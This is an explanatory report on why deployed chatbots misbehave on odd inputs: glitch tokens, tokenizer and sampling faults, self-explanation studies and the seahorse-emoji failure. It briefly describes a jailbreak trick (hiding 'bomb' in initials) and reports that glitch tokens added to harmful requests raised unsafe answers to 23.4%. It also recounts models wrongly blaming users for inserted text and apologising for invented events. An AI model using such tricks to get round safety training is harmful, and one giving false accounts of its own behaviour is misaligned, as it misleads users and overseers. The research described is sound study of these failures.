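# How deployed chatbots fail on unusual inputs, and how their makers respond

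## What counts as an odd failure, and what lies between a message and a reply?

In July 2026 a blogger sent only three dashes to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5. The model replied with a 10,601-character short story about a woman named Marisol, according to Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*.

Chatbots are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most messages get ordinary answers, but a rare word, an unfinished message, a question with no valid answer or a name on a hidden list can bring out a quirk. A quirk is odd, repeatable behaviour that the maker of a deployed chatbot (one the public can use) did not intend. The input that brings it out is the trigger.

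A behaviour counts as a repeatable quirk if it appears far more often after an unusual input than after ordinary input, even if it does not appear every time. When the blogger sent the same three dashes ten times, the replies ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), so some were a line long and others ran to pages.

An ordinary factual error differs from an odd failure because it comes from how the model normally works. Models are trained to always guess the next word, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, so a model without the facts tends to make them up unless further training teaches it to decline. Many different questions can produce a wrong date, for example. A wrong answer starts to look like an odd failure when one particular input repeatedly produces it in the same strange form.

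Deliberate attacks differ from odd failures in the sender's purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone designs to get around a model's safety training, for instance by hiding the word "bomb" in the initials of a harmless phrase. The distinction can become less clear once a quirk is publicized, because people who want to misuse the chatbot also read about it. In an outage, the service returns an error or nothing at all, whereas a chatbot with a quirk still answers.

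### The path of one message

Companies seldom publish in full what happens between a user's message and a chatbot's reply. OpenAI (2025) did so for gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download, in a guide that works through the example "What is 2 + 2?"

Before a question reaches the model, software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains instructions from the company or from a developer who builds on the model. In OpenAI's format, the opening text gives the model's identity, the current date and the amount of reasoning to do, and the developer's instructions follow. The system prompt can matter a good deal. Anthropic found that two of its 2026 models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and according to its report on those models, it repaired this largely by editing the system prompt of its own website. People who use the same models elsewhere may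 not get that repair.

Some products add still more hidden text. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) sent Claude the words "see the below" and a dash. The replies were full of references to family members, colleagues and research projects, because Anthropic's app had inserted saved notes from earlier conversations.

The software then wraps everything in a chat template, which uses hidden markers to separate the speakers. One marker opens a message, a word such as "user" names the speaker, and further markers open and close the content. The text ends with a new opening marker and the word "assistant" after the question, and the model continues from there. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly without the template.

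Next, a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. In OpenAI's tokenizer, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Both 2s become 17, which is that token's place in a list and has nothing to do with the quantity two.

The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table learned during training. This row, called the token's embedding, is a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculation. OLMo 3 32B, an open model studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), represents each token as 5,120 numbers and passes them through 64 layers, which mix in information from earlier tokens. Training adjusts a common token's row many times, but if a token hardly ever appeared in training, its row may be close to meaningless.

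The model's last layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a common method, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%.

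Take an invented case with just three candidates to follow "The sky is", and a threshold of 99%:

| Candidate | Score | Probability | After the cut | If a fault removes "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.0 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| grey | 3.6 | 19.7% | 19.8% | 97.3% |
| a Thai greeting | 0.0 | 0.5% | 0% | 2.7% |

"Blue" and "grey" together pass the 99% cutoff, so the software drops the Thai greeting and picks between the other two at random. About one reply in five will have "grey" even when nothing is wrong, which is why the same question can get different answers. The last column shows what happens if the software loses the most probable token before applying the cutoff. "Grey" alone falls short of 99%, so the Thai greeting stays in, and about one reply in 37 will contain it although the model's scores have not changed. A low value of a setting called temperature concentrates the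 probability on the top candidates, and at zero the software should always take the first.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for each new token until it produces a stop marker. For the sum, gpt-oss first generates brief hidden reasoning that identifies the problem as simple arithmetic, and then generates the visible answer.

The reply may still have to pass a filter, a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and can block a reply or cut it off. In some of the blogger's runs, the screen showed a single symbol while the usage record showed 45 to 70 tokens, so the model had generated text that a filter then withheld. Filters can also change which model answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 describes cybersecurity filters that pass requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Finally, the app removes the markers and the hidden reasoning and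 displays what remains. If this step fails, markers or hidden reasoning appear on the screen.

### Base models and post-training

The model in the middle of this path is trained in two rounds. The first produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are common in writing. It does not divide text into a user's turns and its own. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to teach it to treat one block of text as a user's request and the next as its own reply, and to keep to a steady character and a set of rules. Post-training adjusts the base model rather than replacing it, so the model can still continue a novel, a log file or a half-written letter. It can also still write like a user, since post-training, as Nicholls points out, involves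 countless examples of users' messages.

### Similar symptoms, different faults

Each step can fail on its own. The chat template can be wrong even when the model is sound. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a gpt-oss user lists places where the template shipped with the model departs from OpenAI's published format. A token can have a poor embedding, rewards in post-training can teach the model an odd habit, and a filter can block a harmless sentence.

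The symptom alone rarely shows which of these has happened. Gibberish can come from a glitch token, which the model mishandles because the token appeared rarely or never in training. It can also come from serving software, the code and hardware settings that run a finished model. OpenAI (2024), for example, traced nonsensical replies to incorrect calculations on some of its processors. The pattern of cases is a better guide. A glitch token should cause trouble for anyone who types it for as long as the company runs that model, while a serving fault affects people whose messages have nothing in common and ends when engineers undo the change that caused it.

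Even that test can give unclear results. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three serving faults at once. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third could drop the most probable token. The faults affected different platforms at different rates, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The complaints looked to Anthropic like random degradation with no single cause.

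### Asking the chatbot

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a July 2026 thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that when people asked Claude why it had behaved strangely after the "see the below" prompt, it repeatedly and wrongly answered that the user had written the text.

A chatbot's explanation of its behaviour is also generated text, produced by the same process as the behaviour itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt such explanations, since that process has no access to information about its own workings. Anthropic checked one explanation against the model's internal activity. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Its internal activity showed two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Claude had learned to explain addition from human explanations, which describe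 a different method from the one it had learned to use.

Wording can also affect how a model responds. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own distress from 1 to 7 at each step. Some runs included a useless tool described as resetting the model's "internal processing state". After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, though the task was still impossible.

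*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to self-inspection. In their version of the experiment, on four open models, the prompt alone sometimes pushed the model towards a concept, and the models often reported tampering in those cases too. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

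*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best argument for listening to models' explanations of their own answers. It tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. Across 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, which suggests some self-knowledge. However, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observer models into a wrong prediction. The study also covered only routine yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A quirk is by definition not routine, and it may arise in a filter or server that the model can't observe, so even perfect introspection would miss it.

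It is sensible to treat a chatbot's account of itself as a lead to check. The blogger with the three dashes did this, and Claude correctly predicted one of the study's main results before anyone had measured it, but two of Claude's claims about its own workings failed when tested. Apologies and confessions deserve even less credit. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows ChatGPT apologising for recommending a giraffe as chief executive in a conversation that never took place. When news reports treated the output of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, as an admission, Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) called that reporting a lie.

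### Screenshots and better evidence

Forging a screenshot takes only a minute with an image editor. In May 2024, when people were sharing strange answers from Google's AI search summaries, Google's *AI Overviews* acknowledged odd and wrong results but also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots", though Google had an obvious interest in saying so. Genuine screenshots can mislead as well. *OpenAI’s Nick Turley denies ChatGPT ad tests* (Storyboard18, 2025) reported that when users posted what looked like advertisements in ChatGPT, an OpenAI executive replied that the images were "either not real or not ads". A screenshot also leaves out the system prompt, the saved notes and how many ordinary replies came before the startling one. For example, Nicholls's first attempt with "see the below" got a sensible answer, that nothing had arrived.

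Better evidence starts with the exact input, character for character. One reader of the LessWrong thread could not reproduce the behaviour until someone pointed out that it needed a different dash. The model version and date matter because companies change things without announcing it. After 2 August, for example, Nicholls could no longer trigger the quirk reliably in Opus 5. The settings matter too, including the system prompt, saved memory, the amount of reasoning and whether the message went through the website or the developer interface.

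The number of trials also matters, because a quirk that appears one time in ten will be absent from ten straight attempts about 35% of the time. A few failures are therefore weak evidence against it, but a longer run can be informative. One participant in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* saw the behaviour in about 70% of attempts, while another got nothing in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the developer interface. At a 70% rate, the chance of 30 straight misses with the same prompt and setup is far less than one in a trillion, so something in the setup must have differed. Others in the thread suspected that Anthropic's servers handled some accounts differently.

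A control input helps show whether the supposed trigger causes the odd reply. Austin's Nerdy Things sent "hi" as a control and got replies averaging 34 tokens, compared with 96 for two dashes and 1,326 for three. The blogger made 649 calls through Amazon's cloud service and 720 directly to Anthropic, and published the scripts and raw responses. When a short system prompt describing a chat with a user was added, none of 24 attempts produced an unwanted document. This is strong evidence that the prompt has an effect, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in eight. The quirk appeared on both services, which suggests that it comes from the model or something else they share, and makes a fault specific to Amazon's servers unlikely.

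## Why can a single word break a chatbot?

In early 2023, when people asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported this and more than a hundred similar cases. *Entering These “Unspeakable” Words Breaks ChatGPT* (Landymore) reported that changing one letter or a capital was enough to make ChatGPT behave normally. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username, and it was a glitch token. The tokenizer treated it as a single unit, but that unit had probably appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

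### How a username becomes a token

A tokenizer gets its vocabulary from a separate training run, before the model's training starts. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes (the small units in which computers store text). It repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbours and joins them into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

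Suppose a tiny collection of text contains "gold" five times, "old" four times and "golf" three times. The letters "o" and "l" stand side by side 12 times, more than any other pair, so they merge first:

| Step | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + l | 12 | ol |
| 2 | ol + d | 9 | old |
| 3 | g + old | 5 | gold |
| 4 | g + ol | 3 | gol |
| 5 | gol + f | 3 | golf |

At step 4, the pair "ol" and "f" is tied for most common, so the program picks one of the tied pairs. After five merges, each of the three words is a single token. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

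The vocabulary keeps every intermediate token. "Ol" and "gol" stay in it, although the tokenizer no longer produces them from this text. A real example comes from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, where the token " TheNitrome" (number 42089) is a by-product of " TheNitromeFan" (number 42090). Both tokens begin with a space.

Byte-pair encoding counts strings without regard to what they mean or where they come from. TheNitromeFan was a prolific member of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members try to count to infinity together. Rumbelow and Watkins traced several of the tokens to the forum's table of top contributors in a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*. One of them was " davidjl", which the tokenizer had cut from the username davidjl123. A single document can be enough to produce such tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several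 long tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model whose tokenizer data is public, to one file that repeated a nonsense variable name.

The model then learns from different text. Landymore reports Rumbelow's explanation that the tokenizer's data was fairly raw and included odd Reddit pages and the hidden workings of websites, while the model's training data was much more selective. A username could therefore be common in the tokenizer's data but almost absent from the model's.

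In most models, training improves a token's embedding only when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, its embedding keeps its random starting values. The embedding may also shrink if the developer uses weight decay, which pulls a model's numbers slightly towards zero at each step. The model uses another row of numbers for each token to calculate that token's score when writing. Training adjusts all these rows at every step, and pushes down the scores of tokens that are never the right answer. A glitch token therefore gives the model a meaningless input, and the model has also learned not to write it. Repeating a string requires both reading and writing it, so the model can fail even at this simple task.

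A space can change which tokens the model receives. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. The tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. When they deleted a space so that the question contained "TheNitrome", the model wrote about curry dishes.

### The 2023 discovery and what OpenAI did

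Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in January 2023, at an AI safety research programme in London. They had grouped tokens by the similarity of their embeddings. To see what each group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few strange strings kept coming up, whatever the group was about. A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about one of them.

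They then asked a version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to repeat all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It repeated the great majority correctly. After a further check with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins judged 241 of these to be just confusing fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and with many others it stopped after the opening quotation mark. The GPT-3 model produced evasions, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, and insults such as "You're a jerk".

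Some of these prompts gave different answers when repeated at temperature zero, a setting that should make the answers identical. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the top candidates for the next token had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors could change their order.

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect ChatGPT's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to find out why it answered "distribute" in particular, but an open model with the same vocabulary offers a clue. For some of that model's glitch tokens, another token scores higher even when the model's internal state points exactly at the glitch token, so any attempt to write the string produces the other word.

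On 14 February 2023, ChatGPT suddenly began to repeat the strings correctly. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post saying that it appeared to have been patched. Watkins (2024) later argued instead, in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, that OpenAI had probably just moved ChatGPT to a new tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, in which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is no longer a single token. This would explain the change without any special repair, but the switch is inferred from the timing and ChatGPT's behaviour, and OpenAI did not announce it.

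The older GPT-3 model also changed during 2023. Early that year, it responded to one string with the same obscene insult every time. By the end of the year, it did so in only about 3% of attempts and repeated the string correctly in the rest. Watkins never found out why, but thinks it unlikely that OpenAI retrained an outdated model because of glitch tokens.

The new tokenizer did not remove every old problem. In June 2023, Willison noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 still misread the string, for example as "jndl" or "JDL". Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which shares GPT-4's tokenizer, repeated it as "justice".

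The new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024 also had glitch tokens. MIT Technology Review reported that, in a list of 100 long Chinese tokens from the new vocabulary, only three were common enough for everyday conversation and the rest came from gambling or pornography. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), a broader comparison, found such tokens in many companies' models. OpenAI's vocabulary was the worst, with pornographic or gambling terms making up over 23% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters.

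### Finding glitch tokens without trying every word

Land and Bartolo search for suspects in a model's own numbers. In most models, the reading and writing tables are separate, and the search looks for reading embeddings of unusually small length, since weight decay shrinks those that training never uses. (The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.)

Some models use one table for both reading and writing, and there the length is a less reliable guide. For these models, Land and Bartolo start from tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders, and average their rows. They then measure how closely every other row points in the same direction:

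distance = 1 − (row · average) ÷ (length of row × length of average)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the distance is near zero, the token's row points the same way as the unused tokens' rows, probably because training has pushed them all down together.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using repetitive prompts that would make a model almost certain to produce an ordinary token. They counted a failure if the suspect token's probability stayed below 1%. To check how many failures this shortlist missed, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, an open model. They found 191 failures, of which 175 (92%) were on the shortlist.

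OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token appeared in it. The suspicion scores closely followed these counts. GPT-J reused GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and 200 of its tokens failed the strict test, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same collection, had only 10 failures. These results are good evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's is a major cause of glitch tokens.

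This method needs a model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their main products. Land and Bartolo could still test a private model by taking suspect strings from open models that share its tokenizer and asking the private model to repeat them. Every OpenAI model they tried that predates GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. Claude 2.1 also failed on a few, but none of the same strings caused trouble in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

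Li and colleagues instead tested behaviour directly, asking seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks, and collected 7,895 across the models. When asked to repeat a glitch token, GPT-4 produced random characters in 72% of cases, largely because many of its glitch tokens were strings of punctuation.

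Their catalogue also suggests that rarity in the training data only partly explains glitch tokens. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with the same tokenizer but different sizes, had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. If rarity were the only cause, the lists should overlap far more.

### GPT-5 and the Abkhaz word

In September 2025, GPT-5 failed at the same simple task as its predecessors. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". (Abkhaz is a language of the Caucasus, and Malayalam is spoken in southern India.)

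Finke could not see GPT-5's embeddings, but OpenAI had just released the gpt-oss models, which share its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Some 936 tokens in gpt-oss had very short embeddings, with lengths of around 2, as Land and Bartolo's method would predict for tokens that never appeared in training. Surprisingly, many of the longest embeddings among non-English tokens, with lengths of about 200, belonged to Abkhaz words and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. The very common token "The" had a length of 233, so the Abkhaz and Chinese tokens looked more like well-trained tokens than unused ones.

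Finke tested whether five OpenAI models had learned the long-embedding Chinese tokens by asking them to translate about 50 of them, four times each. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time, 19 wrong every time, and the other 12 right only some of the time. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

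The 2023 glitch tokens had embeddings close to the average of all embeddings, while Finke's suspects had long embeddings far from it. In GPT-J, most embeddings are about 1 away from the average, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away, and dozens of other suspects are nearly as close. The average is about 1.7 from zero, so an embedding can be close to it without being especially short. This is why Rumbelow and Watkins were wrong when they first guessed that their tokens would have the shortest embeddings.

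The most likely explanation is that training had affected the two groups differently. The 2023 tokens were bunched together, as one would expect if training had barely changed them. Finke's suspect tokens had moved a long way, so they had probably appeared in training at least a few times, but the model hadn't learned them properly. GPT-5 got the language and spelling of the Abkhaz word wrong but kept something close to its meaning, which fits this explanation.

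It is less clear why a few appearances should produce such long embeddings. Part of the reason might be that some common training algorithms make relatively large changes to numbers they seldom update, but Finke did not test this. A commenter on Finke's post also warned that many factors affect an embedding's length, and that only controlled experiments could separate their effects.

Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. The company may have gotten these phrases from GitHub, a site for sharing code, rather than from the websites themselves, because spam and lists of terms to block on GitHub contain them. The models did better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub, but the correlation was moderate (0.448, where 1 is a perfect match), and those phrases may simply be common everywhere.

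### A repair that made things worse, and one that worked

If a model mishandles one token but understands smaller pieces of the same string, the obvious repair is to give it the pieces. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) first tried the simplest version, deleting the merges that create known glitch tokens so that the tokenizer would stop one step earlier.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens, and 22,026 of them (17.17%) failed at least one of three tests: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. Deleting the merges fixed 36.82% of these, or about 8,110 tokens. However, it also broke 9.73% of the 106,230 normal tokens, or about 10,336. The number of failing tokens therefore rose:

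22,026 − 8,110 + 10,336 = 24,252

That is 18.91% of the vocabulary, so the repair did more harm than good. It deleted merges that normal words share with glitch tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without it, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on a word it previously handled well. Deleting more merges to get smaller pieces broke even more normal tokens.

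GlitchPatch lets the unmodified tokenizer split the text, then replaces each known glitch token with smaller tokens that spell exactly the same string. "Infrastructure" stays whole because "rastructure" is only a step in building it and does not appear in the final split. Before the replacement, the model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Afterward, it correctly described it as a library of icons.

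Most of the work goes into choosing the pieces, which happens once, before the model serves any users. A string may have dozens of possible splits, and the best one differs from token to token. GlitchPatch considers any split into normal tokens, makes a cheap estimate of which eight are most promising, and tries those on the model. A split must pass one check each for repetition, spelling and length. It then gets a score from 12 further questions:

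score = fixed ÷ 12 − 2 × (broken ÷ passed before) − 0.02 × (extra tokens ÷ 8)

Suppose the model answers six of the 12 questions correctly with the original glitch token. Splitting the token into three pieces corrects five answers but makes one right answer wrong, so this split scores 5/12 − 2 × 1/6 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.08. Splitting it into four pieces corrects only four answers but adds no errors, and scores about 0.33. GlitchPatch chooses the four-piece split because the formula penalizes new errors heavily. It keeps the original token unless the chosen split scores above 0.05 and passes four final questions.

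Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten open models with six kinds of tokenizer, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. It fixed between 80.50% and 91.04% of the glitch tokens in each model, with a mean of 85.10%, and cut the average share of failing tokens from 14.88% to 2.27%. They compared it with three methods that change the inside of a model:

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added delay |
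|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Signals inside the model as it runs | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | The glitch tokens' embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | A small trained add-on | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that enter the model | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The hours are averages on eight A100 processors, a powerful type of AI chip. The ten models combined have about 1.58 million normal tokens, so even the worst method broke fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

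The last row shows zero because GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token, so a test that gives the model one normal token at a time cannot find any damage. Longer texts are a fairer test, because a replacement could affect how the model handles the words around it. Tang and colleagues asked three models 500 questions each about the ordinary words near a repaired token, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the repair is also safe in practice.

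Easier spelling explains little of the 85.10% result. Smaller pieces might help a model spell and count letters without helping it understand the string, but GlitchPatch still fixed 82.24% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test. The careful choice of pieces also matters. On three of the models, replacing each glitch token with the two tokens that had merged to form it fixed only 38% to 44%. Some tokens can't be repaired this way because they have no usable split, including 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

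The comparison with other methods is less certain than the fix rate, because Tang and colleagues set up and ran all of those methods themselves, and some members of the team had also developed GlitchEdit.

### How common and how harmful are glitch tokens?

If one token in six were badly broken, chatbots would hardly be usable. The high rates depend on what counts as a failure, as the figures for the smaller Llama model show:

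| Definition of a glitch token | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 | 17.17% |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| Fails repetition | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Fails Land and Bartolo's strict test | 556 | 0.43% |

The last row is for Llama 3 and the others are for Llama 3.1, but both have 128,256 tokens. Land and Bartolo's shortlist covered only 2% of the vocabulary, but this probably explains little of the gap, since their full search of OLMo found few extra cases. Their test looks for tokens that a model is almost unable to write. The broader tests also catch familiar tokens whose letters the model miscounts, a mistake chatbots make with many ordinary words. In the models Land and Bartolo examined, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, a range that includes the 0.7% Rumbelow and Watkins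 found in 2023.

The same problem affects estimates of how often people meet glitch tokens. Li and colleagues found that more than 2% of the tokens in three large collections of chatbot conversations and instructions were glitch tokens. At that rate, a 50-token message would have about a 64% chance of containing one. But a token that makes up a noticeable share of ordinary text can't be very rare. The paper's examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 Turbo misspelled, and the common German word "wurden". Much of the 2% must therefore come from ordinary tokens that these older models could not spell or measure.

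Tang and colleagues' results on standard benchmarks give a better idea of everyday harm, and they suggest that a rare string makes no difference for most questions. Only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, even under the broadest definition. GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 questions across the ten models, but only five answers became right and two became wrong.

The effect is much larger when the answer depends on the string itself. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in a question about a named thing, a sentence to copy exactly and a piece of code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the models fail the same tasks with normal tokens, so some of these failures may be ordinary errors. But the repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, which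 shows that the glitch tokens caused many of the failures. A company whose product name or database field is a glitch token could run into the problem every day, even though most users never see it.

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. When Tang and colleagues added them to harmful requests, three models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and the repair reduced this to 6.1%. Companies therefore have a reason to fix even glitch tokens that few people would type by accident.

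### Why do known glitch tokens survive?

The most thorough remedy is a new tokenizer, trained on the same kind of text as the model. Land and Bartolo advise developers to check for neglected tokens after a small test run, before they pay for full training. But an existing model has learned everything in terms of its old tokens, so a company can't replace them without at least substantial retraining. A new tokenizer can also introduce faults, as GPT-4o's did with its Chinese tokens.

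A company could instead keep the vocabulary and train the model further on text that contains the neglected strings. This would address the root cause, but Finke's results suggest that a handful of examples might not be enough, and further training can change other behaviour. Editing the embeddings takes less computation. GlitchEdit, for example, mixes a faulty embedding with those of nearby normal tokens, but in models that use the same embedding table for input and output, the change may also affect what the model writes. Substitution at the input is the easiest to reverse, since the company only has to switch off a list of replacements. However, the list works for only one version of one model, so the company must rebuild it after every update.

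Companies often keep a tokenizer for several generations of models, so its glitch tokens can persist. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's vocabulary for o1, o3 and GPT-5. In 2024, Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens from Chinese lottery advertising in GPT-4o, and in 2025 GPT-5 still could not translate several phrases of the same kind. Training a new model can fix this, but only if the strings appear often enough in the training data. Companies have good reasons to filter out spam and pornography, but the filtering keeps those tokens rare.

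Ordinary testing gives companies little reason to fix glitch tokens, because a repair that changes seven answers in more than 31,000 benchmark attempts will hardly affect a model's published scores. Users who encounter a glitch token are also unlikely to recognise it. Even Tang and colleagues list the odd stories that Claude Opus 5 wrote in response to three dashes as a glitch-token case, although dashes are among the most common characters in text. They also cite a user's report that GPT-6 got stuck repeating a token, which could have many other causes.

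Makers do sometimes respond to a precise report. Land and Bartolo told Google's Gemma team that its tokenizer was wrongly splitting some special tokens, and the team released a fix. The mistake was in the tokenizer's settings, so engineers could correct it without retraining the model. Glitch tokens with poor embeddings used to be much harder to repair, but GlitchPatch took at most about two hours to prepare for any of the ten models. If its results hold for the larger private models, the time a repair takes will no longer be a good reason to leave known glitch tokens in place.

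## Why do chatbots fail over a seahorse emoji or the letters in a word?

Few people type glitch tokens, but chatbots have also failed on simple questions, such as whether there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but in September 2025 ChatGPT said there was, printed a fish or a unicorn, corrected itself and tried again, sometimes going through dozens of animals. In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, Tangermann quotes one run in which GPT-5 printed another unicorn after writing that this was its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER".

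Claude Sonnet 4 failed in much the same way, offering a unicorn and then a wave. It wrote that it could not display emojis reliably, but still described the seahorse as "definitely" in the standard set. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, opens her analysis on vgel.me with similar failures by GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from three different companies.

By then the quirk was almost a year old. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces it to a screenshot that someone posted on 8 October 2024. That post got eight likes in a year, while a similar one on 6 September 2025 got more than 16,000 likes in a month.

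These replies contain two errors with different explanations. The first is the claim that the emoji exists, and the second is the different emoji that the model then prints. Vogel's analysis is mostly about the second.

### How a seahorse becomes a fish

As a model writes, its layers build up an internal state, a long list of numbers that represents what should come next. The last step scores each token by multiplying this state, number by number, by the token's own row of numbers and adding the results.

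*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) retells Vogel's account of how a model continues the text "Yes, the seahorse emoji is". In this account, the model's late layers correctly combine "seahorse" with "emoji". The same kind of combination works for a horse, because a horse emoji exists and the model has learned to produce it. No token matches a seahorse emoji, so the last step gives the highest score to the closest one. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a shorter version of this explanation by Brian Huang, in which the closest token is a fish emoji.

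An invented example shows the arithmetic. Real states have thousands of numbers without neat meanings, but here there are only three, which stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". The state is (2, 1.5, 1) at a middle layer and (2, 1.5, 3) at the last one:

| Candidate | Its row | Score at the middle layer | Score at the last layer | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 51% |
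| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 31% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11% |
| Pizza emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7% |

At the last layer, the fish emoji scores 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 5. A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would score 6.5 and get about 70% of the probability. Because no such emoji exists, the fish comes first, even though the model's state is the same. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the tokens that exist, so this step can't indicate that even the best match is poor. The horse scores only slightly lower than the fish, which would explain why different runs print different animals.

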